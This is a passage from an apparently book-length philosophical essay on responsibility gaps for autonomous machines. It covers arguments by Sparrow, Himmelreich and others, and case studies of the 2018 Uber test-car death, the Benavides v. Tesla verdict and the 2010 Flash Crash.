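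That leaves the machine, which Sparrow argues people could hold responsible only if they could punish it, and punishment requires something that can suffer. The suffering would also have to matter morally, so that anyone who punished an innocent machine would owe it compensation. A machine like that would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a human would still risk a person's life. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control but understand too little to bear the blame themselves. He expects machines to reach this intermediate stage and finds it hard to imagine them developing far enough beyond it to be responsible for what they do.

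The argument therefore needs a machine that makes choices in a demanding sense, and Sparrow admits that this sense remains "somewhat mysterious". It is hard to say whether a given weapon qualifies. Lauwaert and Oimann mention the Kargu-2 drone, which, according to a UN panel of experts on Libya, may have attacked retreating soldiers without a data link to its operator. Such a drone would be acting without supervision, but it would not necessarily be choosing its targets in Sparrow's sense. If it isn't, then by his own comparison with artillery, the commander is responsible.

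He also doesn't think a rule requiring a person to approve every attack would last. Air combat is becoming too fast for human decisions, and the enemy can jam the radio link. Once one country drops the rule, the others will feel pressure to follow.

Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that someone should accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does, in return for the prestige of a high office. This answers Sparrow's objection that punishing the commander would be unfair to her, because she has agreed to it. If she has done nothing wrong, though, her agreement may be a good reason to make her resign or pay compensation, but it does not make her culpable. The leaders Dennis Thompson describes, who "take responsibility" for failures they did not cause, are in much the same position.

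### Answering for a risk

The main reply to both Matthias and Sparrow is that people who knowingly use an unpredictable machine are responsible for the risk they take. Lauwaert and Oimann give the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. She had no control over the car at that moment and did not know the seizure was coming, but she knew she might have one and chose to drive. Lauwaert and Oimann think most people would hold her responsible. In the same way, commanders know or should know that an autonomous weapon may kill civilians, and owners know or should know that a self-driving car may hit a cyclist.

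The example is a good objection to the claim that lack of control always excuses. It applies less well to every use of a learning machine, because the driver seems to have done something wrong by getting into the car. Suppose instead that she has had no seizures for fifteen years, her doctors have cleared her to drive, and the law allows it. The cyclist's injuries are just as bad, but it is much harder to say what she should have done differently. Lauwaert and Oimann make a similar argument against Sparrow, that an officer who arms a child soldier is responsible for the civilians the child kills. But it is wrong to send children into battle even if they shoot nobody, so we can learn little from the officer's guilt about a weapon that may be lawful to use.

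Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, gives a more exact version of the reply. On his definition, a commander controls an outcome if she can give an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if she gave the order and would not occur otherwise. Suppose she sends a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and it bombs a particular group of soldiers. She did not control whether it bombed that group, because in a similar situation the same order might have led it to bomb another group, or none. She did control whether the drone went out, and so whether there was a risk of bombing. Himmelreich calls the bombing of that group a particular outcome and the risk of bombing a probabilistic one.

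Himmelreich illustrates this with a killer who has two victims at his mercy and starts a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer controls only that one of them will die, not which one, but nobody would excuse him for that reason. Himmelreich concludes that control over a risk is enough to meet the control condition.

The commander may have good intentions, however, so Himmelreich adds another example. A mountain rescue commander sends rangers after an injured climber, knowing the danger, and the climber and a ranger die. She must explain her decision, and may owe the families an apology, but whether she is to blame depends on what she knew and whether she was reckless. Himmelreich's argument therefore shows that somebody is answerable for the use of an autonomous weapon, but not that somebody is culpable, and he does not claim otherwise.

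Marta knew that a learning cart might hit someone, so she owes the injured customer an account of why she ran it. If her reasons were good enough, she is answerable but not culpable.

### Twenty errors in two million

A careful person can foresee roughly how many errors a machine will make without being able to foresee which cases it will get wrong. Suppose a pharmacy chain installs a program that reads handwritten prescriptions. The program misreads one in 100,000, and the chain handles two million a year, so the expected number of errors per year is 2,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 20. If the errors are independent, the yearly total will fall between 12 and 29 in about 96 years out of 100, and the chance of a year with no errors is about two in a billion. But for any single prescription, the best forecast is always that the program will read it correctly.

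The chain's director did not foresee the error that put a particular patient in hospital, but she did foresee about twenty errors of that type. The knowledge condition requires her to have known what might happen, but not to whom. A drunk driver can meet it without knowing which pedestrian he will hit.

Matthias anticipates this in a footnote. He grants that people can predict a learning machine statistically, for instance that 97 per cent of elevators operate within one per cent of their optimum. But he says this does not rule out errors and so does not usefully answer the question of responsibility.

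He is right about the single error. A patient who asks who misread her prescription cannot learn this from the rate. Nobody singled her out, and nobody could have prevented the error by taking special care with her prescription. But the rate is very useful for judging the decision to install the program. Suppose the staff it replaced misread one prescription in 20,000. They would have made about 100 errors a year, so the program spares some 80 patients a year, and the director has a good defence for installing it. Suppose also that a second person could catch three in four of the remaining errors with a quick, inexpensive check, and the director refuses to pay for it. She is then to blame for about fifteen of the twenty errors a year, even if nobody can say which fifteen.

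Matthias comes close to this in another footnote, where he says the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators if the manual did not properly warn of the dangers. He calls this "a different point". It is, if the only question is who caused one delay, but a person deciding whether to install the machine has to think about all the delays together.

The lung cancer program supports the same conclusion. Its designers set it to report cancer whenever the result was uncertain, so most of its errors would be false alarms and very few would be missed cancers. The designers could not predict individual errors, but they chose which kind would be more common.

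The calculation also requires someone to know the error rate. By a statistical rule of thumb, n error-free trials give 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below 3 in n. If the chain tried the program on 10,000 prescriptions and saw no mistakes, it would have ruled out only rates above three in 10,000, and a rate of three in 10,000 would mean 600 errors a year. It would need 300,000 error-free trials to be as confident that the rate is below one in 100,000. A director who claims to have been careful has to show evidence of this kind, and one who tested little cannot use her ignorance as an excuse.

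Even good tests have limits, because errors may share a cause. If the program confuses a new drug's name with an older one's, hundreds of patients may get the wrong medicine in a week, which the average from previous years would not predict. Lauwaert and Oimann concede that a responsibility gap may remain when the consequences are unforeseeable. Some product liability laws give manufacturers a development-risk defence in such cases.

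How often that happens depends on how broadly one describes the type of harm. If "the machine may hurt someone" is enough, everyone who runs a learning machine could have foreseen the harm, and there is almost never a gap. If the description has to include the exact mechanism, such as low sun, wet gravel and the noise of a hose, nearly every accident is unforeseeable. A sensible description is specific enough for a careful person to act on. Marta acted on the thought that the cart might hit a customer. The thought that the program may mishandle new drug names is also specific enough, because the pharmacy director can have someone check those names first.

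### A gap in control

In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) think that philosophers should stop looking for responsibility gaps because there are none. They define a responsibility gap as a case where an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting, but no human being can be blamed. They argue that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to attribute it, and that people can have a reason to do something only if doing it is possible. So if blame is fitting, someone can attribute it, and the two halves of the definition contradict each other.

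This works against their definition but not against a looser one, on which blame only has to seem called for, because people can keep feeling that blame is due when there is no good reason for it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would agree that this happens, and much of their paper explains why. They say some people overlook an excuse and treat an accident as a wrong. Others look for blame only near the accident and overlook the people they call enablers, such as designers, manufacturers and regulators. If a self-driving car crashes because its engineers were negligent, the engineers are indirectly to blame, although none of them was near the crash.

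They also reject the comparison that Sparrow and Himmelreich both use, which asks whether a human being would be responsible for doing what the machine did. They say a machine without moral understanding is more like a young child, and nobody thinks blame is missing when a young child does damage. This is a fair objection to Himmelreich's definition, but the one-person and predictable-machine questions avoid it because neither puts a human being in the machine's place.

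Veluwenkamp and Hindriks propose looking for control gaps instead. An agent has a control gap if the causal control it has falls short of the moral control it should have or emulate. They say "emulate" because a machine that cannot understand moral reasons may still behave as if it responded to them. In practice, an agent with a control gap exposes others to more risk than is morally acceptable for an agent of its type. A drunk driver has a control gap, but a sober driver who hits someone because the sun is in her eyes does not, however terrible the result, if she was neither negligent nor reckless.

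The people who build and regulate a machine have a duty to ensure that it has no control gap. If they fail, they are to blame for the gap even before anyone gets hurt, and indirectly to blame for the harm if someone does. Making the machine a moral agent would close the gap, but nobody can do that at present. Builders and regulators can instead give operators meaningful human control, so that the operators understand the machine and can correct it. They can also add safety barriers or restrict where the machine may operate, for example by keeping drones away from built-up areas.

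A safety barrier would solve much of the problem in Matthias's elevator example. The manufacturer could add a fixed rule, outside the part that learns, which sends a car to anyone who has waited five minutes. The software would still make unpredictable mistakes, but none would leave anyone waiting half an hour. Matthias was right that designers cannot remove the errors from a system that learns by trial and error, but he overlooked that they can often limit the harm from errors they cannot predict.

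The idea of a control gap helps less when people disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say that the limit on risk may be lower for machines than for people, and that making fewer mistakes than a person is not enough to make a machine acceptable, but they give no method for setting the limit. Most of the dispute over Sparrow's weapon is about where to set it, since an army that accepts a few unlawful killings per thousand missions and a critic who accepts none will disagree about whether the weapon has a control gap. Even with an agreed limit, machines that meet it will sometimes kill people. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call these deaths accidents, and on their view nobody is to blame for them.

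### Anger with no target

The relatives of people who die in such accidents may still want somebody to punish. The philosopher John Danaher calls this a retribution gap, which Himmelreich summarizes as the practical problem that people's urge for retribution goes unsatisfied because there are no culpable wrongdoers. The worry applies whether or not anyone deserves blame, because people with a strong enough urge may pick a scapegoat, as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci fear.

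In *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, Tollon (2022) imagines bystanders who see a car hit someone and are angry at the driver, then discover that the car has no driver. He follows the philosopher P. F. Strawson, who held that resentment responds to how other people regard us. Resentment is appropriate if the passenger next to you smirks and pours coffee on you, but not if he spills it during turbulence, because then he has an excuse. Small children are exempt from resentment because they are not yet full moral agents, and Tollon puts AI systems in the same category. He raises the possibility that a responsibility gap might open in a broader, social sense even if there is none in the strict sense, since people do not always stop being angry when they learn that their anger has no proper target. But he concludes that exempting AI systems from blame is appropriate, and that they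 therefore do not undermine the practice of holding people responsible.

Lauwaert and Oimann doubt that a responsibility gap would be so bad even if it existed. They consider two purposes of holding people responsible. One is to prevent the next accident, which a programmer may do by repairing the system, without anyone being punished. The other is to affirm the victim's dignity, which they argue society can do in other ways, such as with a funeral.

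The argument about prevention covers only what happens after the harm. Repairing the machine stops the same mistake from happening again, but the prospect of blame also gives people a reason to test the machine properly beforehand. Someone must also have the job of making the repair, which is a forward-looking responsibility. If nobody has that job, the lack of a culprit may well be a problem.

The argument about dignity is harder to accept in Sparrow's case. A funeral honours the dead soldiers, but it does not tell their relatives who decided to kill them or why, which Sparrow thinks they are entitled to know. A commander who must answer for the risk can explain why she sent the weapon, what she knew about its failures and why she thought the mission justified the danger, though she may be unable to say why it bombed that column. Her account may not satisfy someone who wants punishment,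 but it is more than the relatives would get if everyone involved said only that the machine had done it.

### The two questions applied

Suppose first that Matthias and Sparrow are right that no one is culpable. If one person had designed and installed the elevator and run the building, she still would not have known that it would strand the executive. If a careful person could have predicted the wait, whoever let it happen would be to blame. So, as with Marta's cart, the answer to the one-person question is yes and the answer to the predictable-machine question is no. The answers are the same for Sparrow's weapon. Someone who had both programmed it and sent it out would be no better able to foresee the bombing, but a commander who sent it knowing that it would bomb soldiers who had surrendered would be a war criminal. On these assumptions, both cases are autonomy gaps.

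But the assumption that no one is culpable is often wrong. If the elevator's manufacturer could easily have added a limit on waiting times, he was careless, and there is no gap. The same is true of a commander who sends a weapon to the front without evidence that it can recognise a surrender. An autonomy gap remains only if the harm still seems to call for blame and either nobody could have foreseen that type of harm, or the risk was worth taking and people took reasonable precautions.

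The answers also depend on which harm one asks about, as the pharmacy shows. For one misread prescription, with good tests and a second check in place, the first answer is yes and the second is no, so there is an autonomy gap if the patient's injury seems to call for blame. The total of twenty errors a year is predictable, so the program's unpredictability cannot excuse anyone, and the director has to justify that total. Thompson advised investigators of organisations to describe the outcome narrowly, but when a machine rarely fails, a wider description is often what lets them find someone responsible.

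Sparrow's discussion of the programmers also allows for a many-hands gap, though he does not discuss one. He says that if the manufacturer discloses that the weapon may attack the wrong targets, responsibility passes to those who deploy it. In a real army, the warning might go to a procurement office that files it and approves the purchase, and the commander in the field might rely on that approval. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues against Sparrow that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible for what such weapons do. It can do so only if the warning is passed down the chain. Suppose the warning stops at the procurement office, and each person had a reasonable excuse for not passing it on or asking for it. One person in all their positions would have known of the danger, so the answer to the one-person question is no. No one would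 be to blame for the soldiers' deaths because of how the army handled the warning, even though the machine killed them.

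## The Uber test-car death of 2018: who answered for a crash under automated driving

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by the ride-hailing company Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving the car, and an Uber employee sat behind the wheel to step in if necessary. The software detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact but did not brake for her. At first sight, this seems to be the kind of accident Matthias had in mind, in which a machine errs in a way nobody could foresee.

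The fullest public account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Unlike Sheen's inquiry into the Herald, the NTSB does not assign blame, and US law keeps its reports out of civil trials for damages. But the report gives a probable cause and contributing factors, and describes who decided what.

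### What the software took her for

The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with an experimental driving system. The system used cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", and predicted the object's path from its class and previous positions. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the previous positions and treated the object as new. It assumed anything classified as "other" was standing still.

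Herzberg was crossing about 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk, and the car was approaching at about 44 miles per hour.

| Seconds before impact | Class given to Herzberg | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still, then travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, by turns | Standing still or travelling along the next lane |
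| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; software recognises an emergency and holds back the brakes |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Software sounds an alert and plans to slow gently |

The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. She braked only afterwards.

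The software never classed Herzberg as a pedestrian, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. The software could predict such a crossing only by tracking someone it had consistently recognised as a pedestrian. Yet Uber used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators to watch for people crossing mid-block. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such people, and Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

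A careful person who knew how the software worked could have predicted that it would sooner or later misjudge someone crossing mid-block, though nobody could have predicted that it would classify Herzberg as a bicycle 2.6 seconds before the impact. The pharmacy's prescription errors were likewise foreseeable as a type but not individually.

### Why the car did not brake

When the software found that only hard braking could prevent a collision, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber built in this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but she got no alert when it began. If the danger remained after that second, the car would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gently, even though braking hard would have lowered the speed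 of impact and made it less likely to kill a person.

The software determined whether a collision was avoidable using braking limits that Uber had chosen. It could brake at no more than 0.71 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and could increase the braking force only gradually. Police tests showed that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road.

Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 73 feet from the point of impact when the software recognised the emergency. A car's stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice its deceleration. From 43 miles per hour, a car would stop in about 87 feet at 0.71 g and 68 feet at 0.92 g if the brakes acted immediately. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so even if the car had braked hard at that point, it would probably still have hit Herzberg, but much more slowly.

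Volvo had fitted the car with its own collision warning and automatic emergency brakes, which could recognise pedestrians. Uber switched these off whenever its own software was driving, which Volvo had made possible. The companies said this was because their radars used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other, and because the brakes had no way to decide between conflicting commands.

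Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system working, varying Herzberg's movement in 20 ways. The car avoided her in 17 and struck her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But the British organisation Thatcham Research also found, in a closed-course test with a dummy pushing a bicycle, that an ordinary car of this model either avoided the collision or slowed significantly.

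Before Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it changed its radar frequency and worked out with Volvo which braking command should take priority. It also removed the one-second delay and made the software keep an object's previous positions when its class changed. Uber said that in a simulation of the crash, the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. These repairs show that the dangerous features were design choices that people could change within months. They don't prove that anyone was negligent in March, because a repair is easier to see in hindsight.

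### The operator and her employer

An attentive driver could have avoided Herzberg. The NTSB estimates that such a driver would have had two to four seconds to see her and start braking. The operator was looking down at the centre console, where she had put her phone, and records show that it was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She looked down for 34 per cent of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. On the previous lap, she had looked away for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. She told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet just before the crash, but its data showed no interaction.

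Uber prohibited phone use and required operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel. It filmed them but rarely reviewed the video, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, it caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash.

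Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person. It said that a new tablet made recording simpler and that the change allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reports that other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, kept two people in each car. A second person could have noticed the danger, and would also have discouraged the operator from watching television.

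The NTSB describes the operator's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop monitoring a machine that seldom fails. People become worse at catching failures as the machine becomes more reliable. Uber's precautions relied on a person to keep monitoring the car, which people are known to do badly. But the operator's conduct was more than a lapse of attention, because she had set up the phone before the trip began.

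The board gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. Another factor it listed was that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. The city had put up signs forbidding people to cross there, but it had also laid decorative brick in the median in a pattern that looked like a footpath. It replaced the brick with rocks after the crash.

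The last contributing factor the board listed was insufficient oversight of testing by Arizona's transport department. Arizona did not require an application from companies that tested with a person in the car. The federal road safety agency invited but did not require companies to submit safety reports, and it did not evaluate the reports it received. Sixteen companies had submitted one, while 62 held testing permits in California alone.

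### Who faced charges

In March 2019, eight months before the NTSB adopted its report, the Yavapai County Attorney announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The company had already settled with members of Herzberg's family, so no civil jury heard their claims. In 2020 a grand jury indicted the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. No manager, engineer or public official faced charges.

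Prosecutors in the ferry case charged directors as well as crew but won no convictions. In Tempe, they convicted only the person most directly involved in the death. Neither outcome matches the investigators' findings.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the human operator in such cases a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. People blame the operator, who had only limited control over what the automated system did, and this protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

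One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions where the plane was normally flown by automation. Public accounts focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on how automation had shaped their skills and the situation they faced.

Elish's idea only partly fits the Tempe crash. Vasquez had a steering wheel, a brake pedal, training and a clear view, but she was watching television on her phone. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, citing Elish, describe scapegoating as holding people culpable when they had no fair capacity to avoid the wrong. By that standard Vasquez was not simply a scapegoat, because she could easily have put the phone away.

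If the operator had instead left her phone at home and let her mind wander for six seconds after an hour of uneventful driving, the crash would have been the same, and the law might still have treated her as the driver. Blaming her alone would have been unfair, because Uber had given her a task few people can do reliably.

If the prosecution made a mistake, it was stopping at Vasquez. Blame can be missing, as in a responsibility gap, but one person can also receive blame that several people should share. Misplaced blame is harder to notice from outside than missing blame, because somebody has been convicted and the case appears closed.

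### A jury that divided the fault

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami had to divide the fault for a crash between the driver and the manufacturer. One night in 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and reached for it, and the car ran through the end of a T-junction and hit a parked vehicle. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the vehicle. The crash killed her and seriously injured him.

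Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame, and pointed out that his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much. In August 2025 the jury assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, bringing the company's total to about $243 million. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

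The verdict treats both the driver's inattention and the company's design as faults, which the criminal case in Tempe did not do. It also shows that a court can make a company pay damages for encouraging complacency, even when a distracted person was at the wheel.

However, the percentages are less precise than they look. The jury had to divide 100 percent of the fault between the two parties it was asked to consider, so it could not assign a share to a regulator that had allowed the system onto the road. Thompson's doubt about whether individual shares of blame add up to the whole harm doesn't arise in such a trial, because the shares must total 100 percent. The punitive damages are not part of this division. They are almost five times Tesla's share of the compensation, so the sums of money alone give a very different impression of who was mainly at fault than the percentages alone.

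### How people assign blame

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues studied how people assign blame between human and machine drivers, a question similar to whether a jury in Tempe would have blamed the software or the operator. Participants judged hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a primary driver and a secondary driver who could intervene, and either could be a human or a machine. The experimenters varied who made a mistake.

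When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a human or a machine. When a human and a machine shared control and both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues concluded that the public might underreact to faults in automated cars, and that these cars could be poorly regulated if safety standards were left to juries. They suggested that national legislation might be necessary.

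The Miami verdict is consistent with this result, since the jury assigned McGee twice Tesla's share of the fault. But one verdict cannot confirm a general tendency, and McGee's fault may have been greater. The jury also awarded punitive damages against Tesla, which shows that jurors who put most of the fault on a driver may still punish the manufacturer severely. Participants in the experiments judged short descriptions, without hearing weeks of evidence about what a company knew.

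An experiment outside driving gave a different result. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) ran two surveys of 200 people each about bail decisions. They based the descriptions on 100 real Florida cases in which a commercial program had scored each defendant's risk of reoffending or missing a court date. One survey compared an AI adviser with a human adviser, and the other compared an AI decision-maker with a human one.

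Participants rated the AI and the human similarly on blame, liability and having caused the outcome. But they were more inclined to say that a human had the task, the authority and the obligation to protect people's rights or prevent further offences. They wanted both the AI and the human to justify their decisions.

The two results may be compatible. Lima and colleagues compared an AI and a human doing the same job, whereas Awad and colleagues had people divide blame between two drivers who had both failed in one car. People may blame a machine heavily when they judge it alone, and less when a careless human is also involved. If so, a human operator gives the company some protection from public anger as well as serving as a safety measure, which is close to Elish's point. Neither experiment establishes who deserves the blame. People in the bail study were willing to hold a program liable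 for compensation, although a program has no money and cannot feel remorse.

### Who counts as being in control

Participants in Awad's experiments considered two drivers, and the Miami jury considered one driver and one company. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci list many more parties behind a single automated car, including the driver, the driving system, the manufacturer, the company that supplied the digital systems, perhaps another that supplied the machine learning, and other drivers who contribute data. They also include the agencies that set technical standards, regulate traffic, and train and license drivers. Any of these parties might contribute to a crash and still have a legitimate excuse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci see this "many-hands" problem as older than AI, which adds new versions of it.

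The list fits Tempe fairly well, with Volvo as the manufacturer and Uber as the supplier of the driving system. But it has no separate entry for an employer, and much of Uber's part in the crash came from that role. Uber decided how many people sat in each car, how long they worked and whether anyone checked the videos. The car's makers could have kept perfect software records without knowing about any of these decisions.

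Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that lawyers treated Vasquez as the person in control because she could have intervened, and that this notion of control is too narrow. The car was also on the road because Uber wanted to develop unfinished technology there and Arizona wanted to attract technology companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore think that Uber and Arizona are both partly culpable, unless a good defence emerges, and that both owe Herzberg's relatives an explanation.

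Their remedy is meaningful human control, a standard first proposed for autonomous weapons. They use a version that Santoni de Sio and the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven published in 2018, which sets two conditions. The tracking condition requires the whole system, including its people and organisations, to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts around it. The tracing condition requires that, for each relevant action of the system, at least one person involved in its design or use understands what the system can and cannot do, knows that others may rightly hold them responsible, and can live up to that role.

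Neither condition requires constant human supervision. A driverless car on a dedicated lane with readable signs might satisfy both. A system that keeps reprogramming itself, like Matthias's elevator, might fail both because nobody can show that it still responds to its designers' reasons.

In Tempe the tracking condition clearly failed, since a person in the road is about the strongest reason a driver can have to brake. The tracing condition is harder to judge. Vasquez had passed her training, and the NTSB found that she understood how the system worked. But Uber had not made sure that an ordinary person could stay attentive for a whole shift, and it had no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also did that job, without experience in safety management.

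Meaningful human control mainly addresses the autonomy gap. A company that applied this standard would not put a machine on the road unless somebody understood its weaknesses well enough to answer for using it, and that person could not plead surprise at its behaviour. The standard also helps with one kind of many-hands gap, in which the relevant abilities are scattered. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of managers who have the technical capacity to prevent accidents but lack the motivation, while drivers are motivated but lack the skills. The standard requires an organisation to bring motivation and technical ability together.

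The standard of meaningful human control does much less for a gap that arises because each contribution is small. Every household in the village understood its own bag of weedkiller and could answer for it, but nobody could answer for all fifty bags together. Similarly, fifty firms could each run a fleet of delivery cars under full meaningful human control, and together the cars could block the road to a hospital. Each firm's cars would respond to its reasons, and each firm would have someone who understood the cars, but nobody would control the traffic as a whole. The standard also doesn't settle how much blame each person should bear when several people satisfy the tracing condition.

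### The two questions

Strictly, the two questions do not apply to Herzberg's death, because at least one person was culpable. They are still worth asking about Uber's part in it, for which no individual answered in court.

If one person had cut the crew to a single operator, switched off Volvo's automatic braking, delayed Uber's own, ignored people who cross mid-block and left the videos unwatched, that person would have been to blame. The answer to the one-person question is therefore no. A more predictable car would have changed little, because a careful person who studied the software could already have foreseen this type of failure. If the spread of decisions across Uber excused each employee, it would still excuse them with a predictable car, so the answer to the predictable-machine question is yes. Both answers are the same as for the ferry, and they point to scattered decisions and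 knowledge as the source of any gap. The engineers who designed the software may not have been the people who taught operators about mid-block crossings, and no one had the dedicated job of comparing the design with the training.

The crash would have been closer to an autonomy gap if Uber had kept two attentive operators in the car, left Volvo's automatic braking on and thoroughly tested its software on people crossing mid-block, and the car had still hit Herzberg because of a fault that no reasonable test could reveal. She would then have been in the same position as Marta's customer.

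## The stock market crash of 6 May 2010: many firms' programs acting on one another

Uber wrote the software that failed in Tempe, ran the tests and employed the person at the wheel. No single company had a comparable role in the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, which involved many firms' trading programs, and each firm knew little about what the others had built. That afternoon the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen. No economic news explained the fall or the recovery.

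*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) is the official account of what became known as the Flash Crash. Staff of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), wrote it.

### A selling rule that ignored the price

Share prices had been falling all day on bad economic news from Europe. According to preliminary figures from the SEC and CFTC (2010), the S&P 500, a broad index of US shares, was down 4.35 per cent by 2:40 p.m. and 8.58 per cent a few minutes later.

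At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500. The company owned a large portfolio of shares, and the sale was a hedge that would offset some of the loss if those shares fell. The program that carried out the sale had a single rule, which was to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price and however quickly the sale went through.

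The rule makes sense if heavy trading means many buyers, but volume also rises when the same contracts keep changing hands, as happened here. The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade many times a minute and never hold much for long. They soon began selling to one another, which the regulators' staff called a "hot potato" effect. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports their finding that in 14 seconds these firms traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49 per cent of all trading, and ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. Under the 9 per cent rule, that much trading calls for sales of 2,430 more contracts.

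A simplified calculation shows how the two kinds of program could drive each other. Suppose each contract the fund's program sells changes hands k times within a minute before someone keeps it. Selling s contracts then adds ks to that minute's volume, and because the program sells 9 per cent of volume, it sells a further 0.09ks contracts in the next minute. If k is 5, that is 0.45s, and the effect dies away. If k is 20, it is 1.8s, and the selling nearly doubles every minute. The selling grows when k is above 1 ÷ 0.09, or about 11. The fund company chose the 9 per cent but had no say over k, and the fast traders who determined k did not know about the 9 per cent. The calculation leaves out everyone else in the market, so it illustrates the mechanism but does not prove that trading passed this point.

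By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1 per cent of the number that morning. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise.

Many individual shares were still falling. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture sold for $39.98 at 2:46, for one cent at 2:49 and for $39.51 at 2:50. Some dealers had to keep an offer to buy open at all times, and they did so with "stub quotes", offers at absurd prices that they never expected anyone to accept. When the real buyers withdrew, automatic sell orders reached the stub quotes.

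Between 2:40 and 3:00, people and programs made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60 per cent above or below their 2:40 levels. Many of the orders came from ordinary savers. The exchanges later cancelled trades that were more than 60 per cent off, but FOW reports that many others at badly depressed prices stood. Someone who sold a $40 share for $15 would have got it back, but not someone who sold it for $17.

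### What the trading records show

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and two colleagues, some of whom had worked at the CFTC, examines every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before it. The regulators' staff relied partly on an early version of this work, so their findings and the paper's are not fully independent. The final version sorts more than 15,000 accounts by how they traded and classes sixteen as high-frequency traders. Those sixteen did about 34 per cent of all trading on the three days before the crash.

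The sixteen high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and slower intermediaries, whom the paper calls market makers, never held more than 1,500. Neither group could absorb a sale of 75,000 contracts. Shortly before the pause, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price dropped further.

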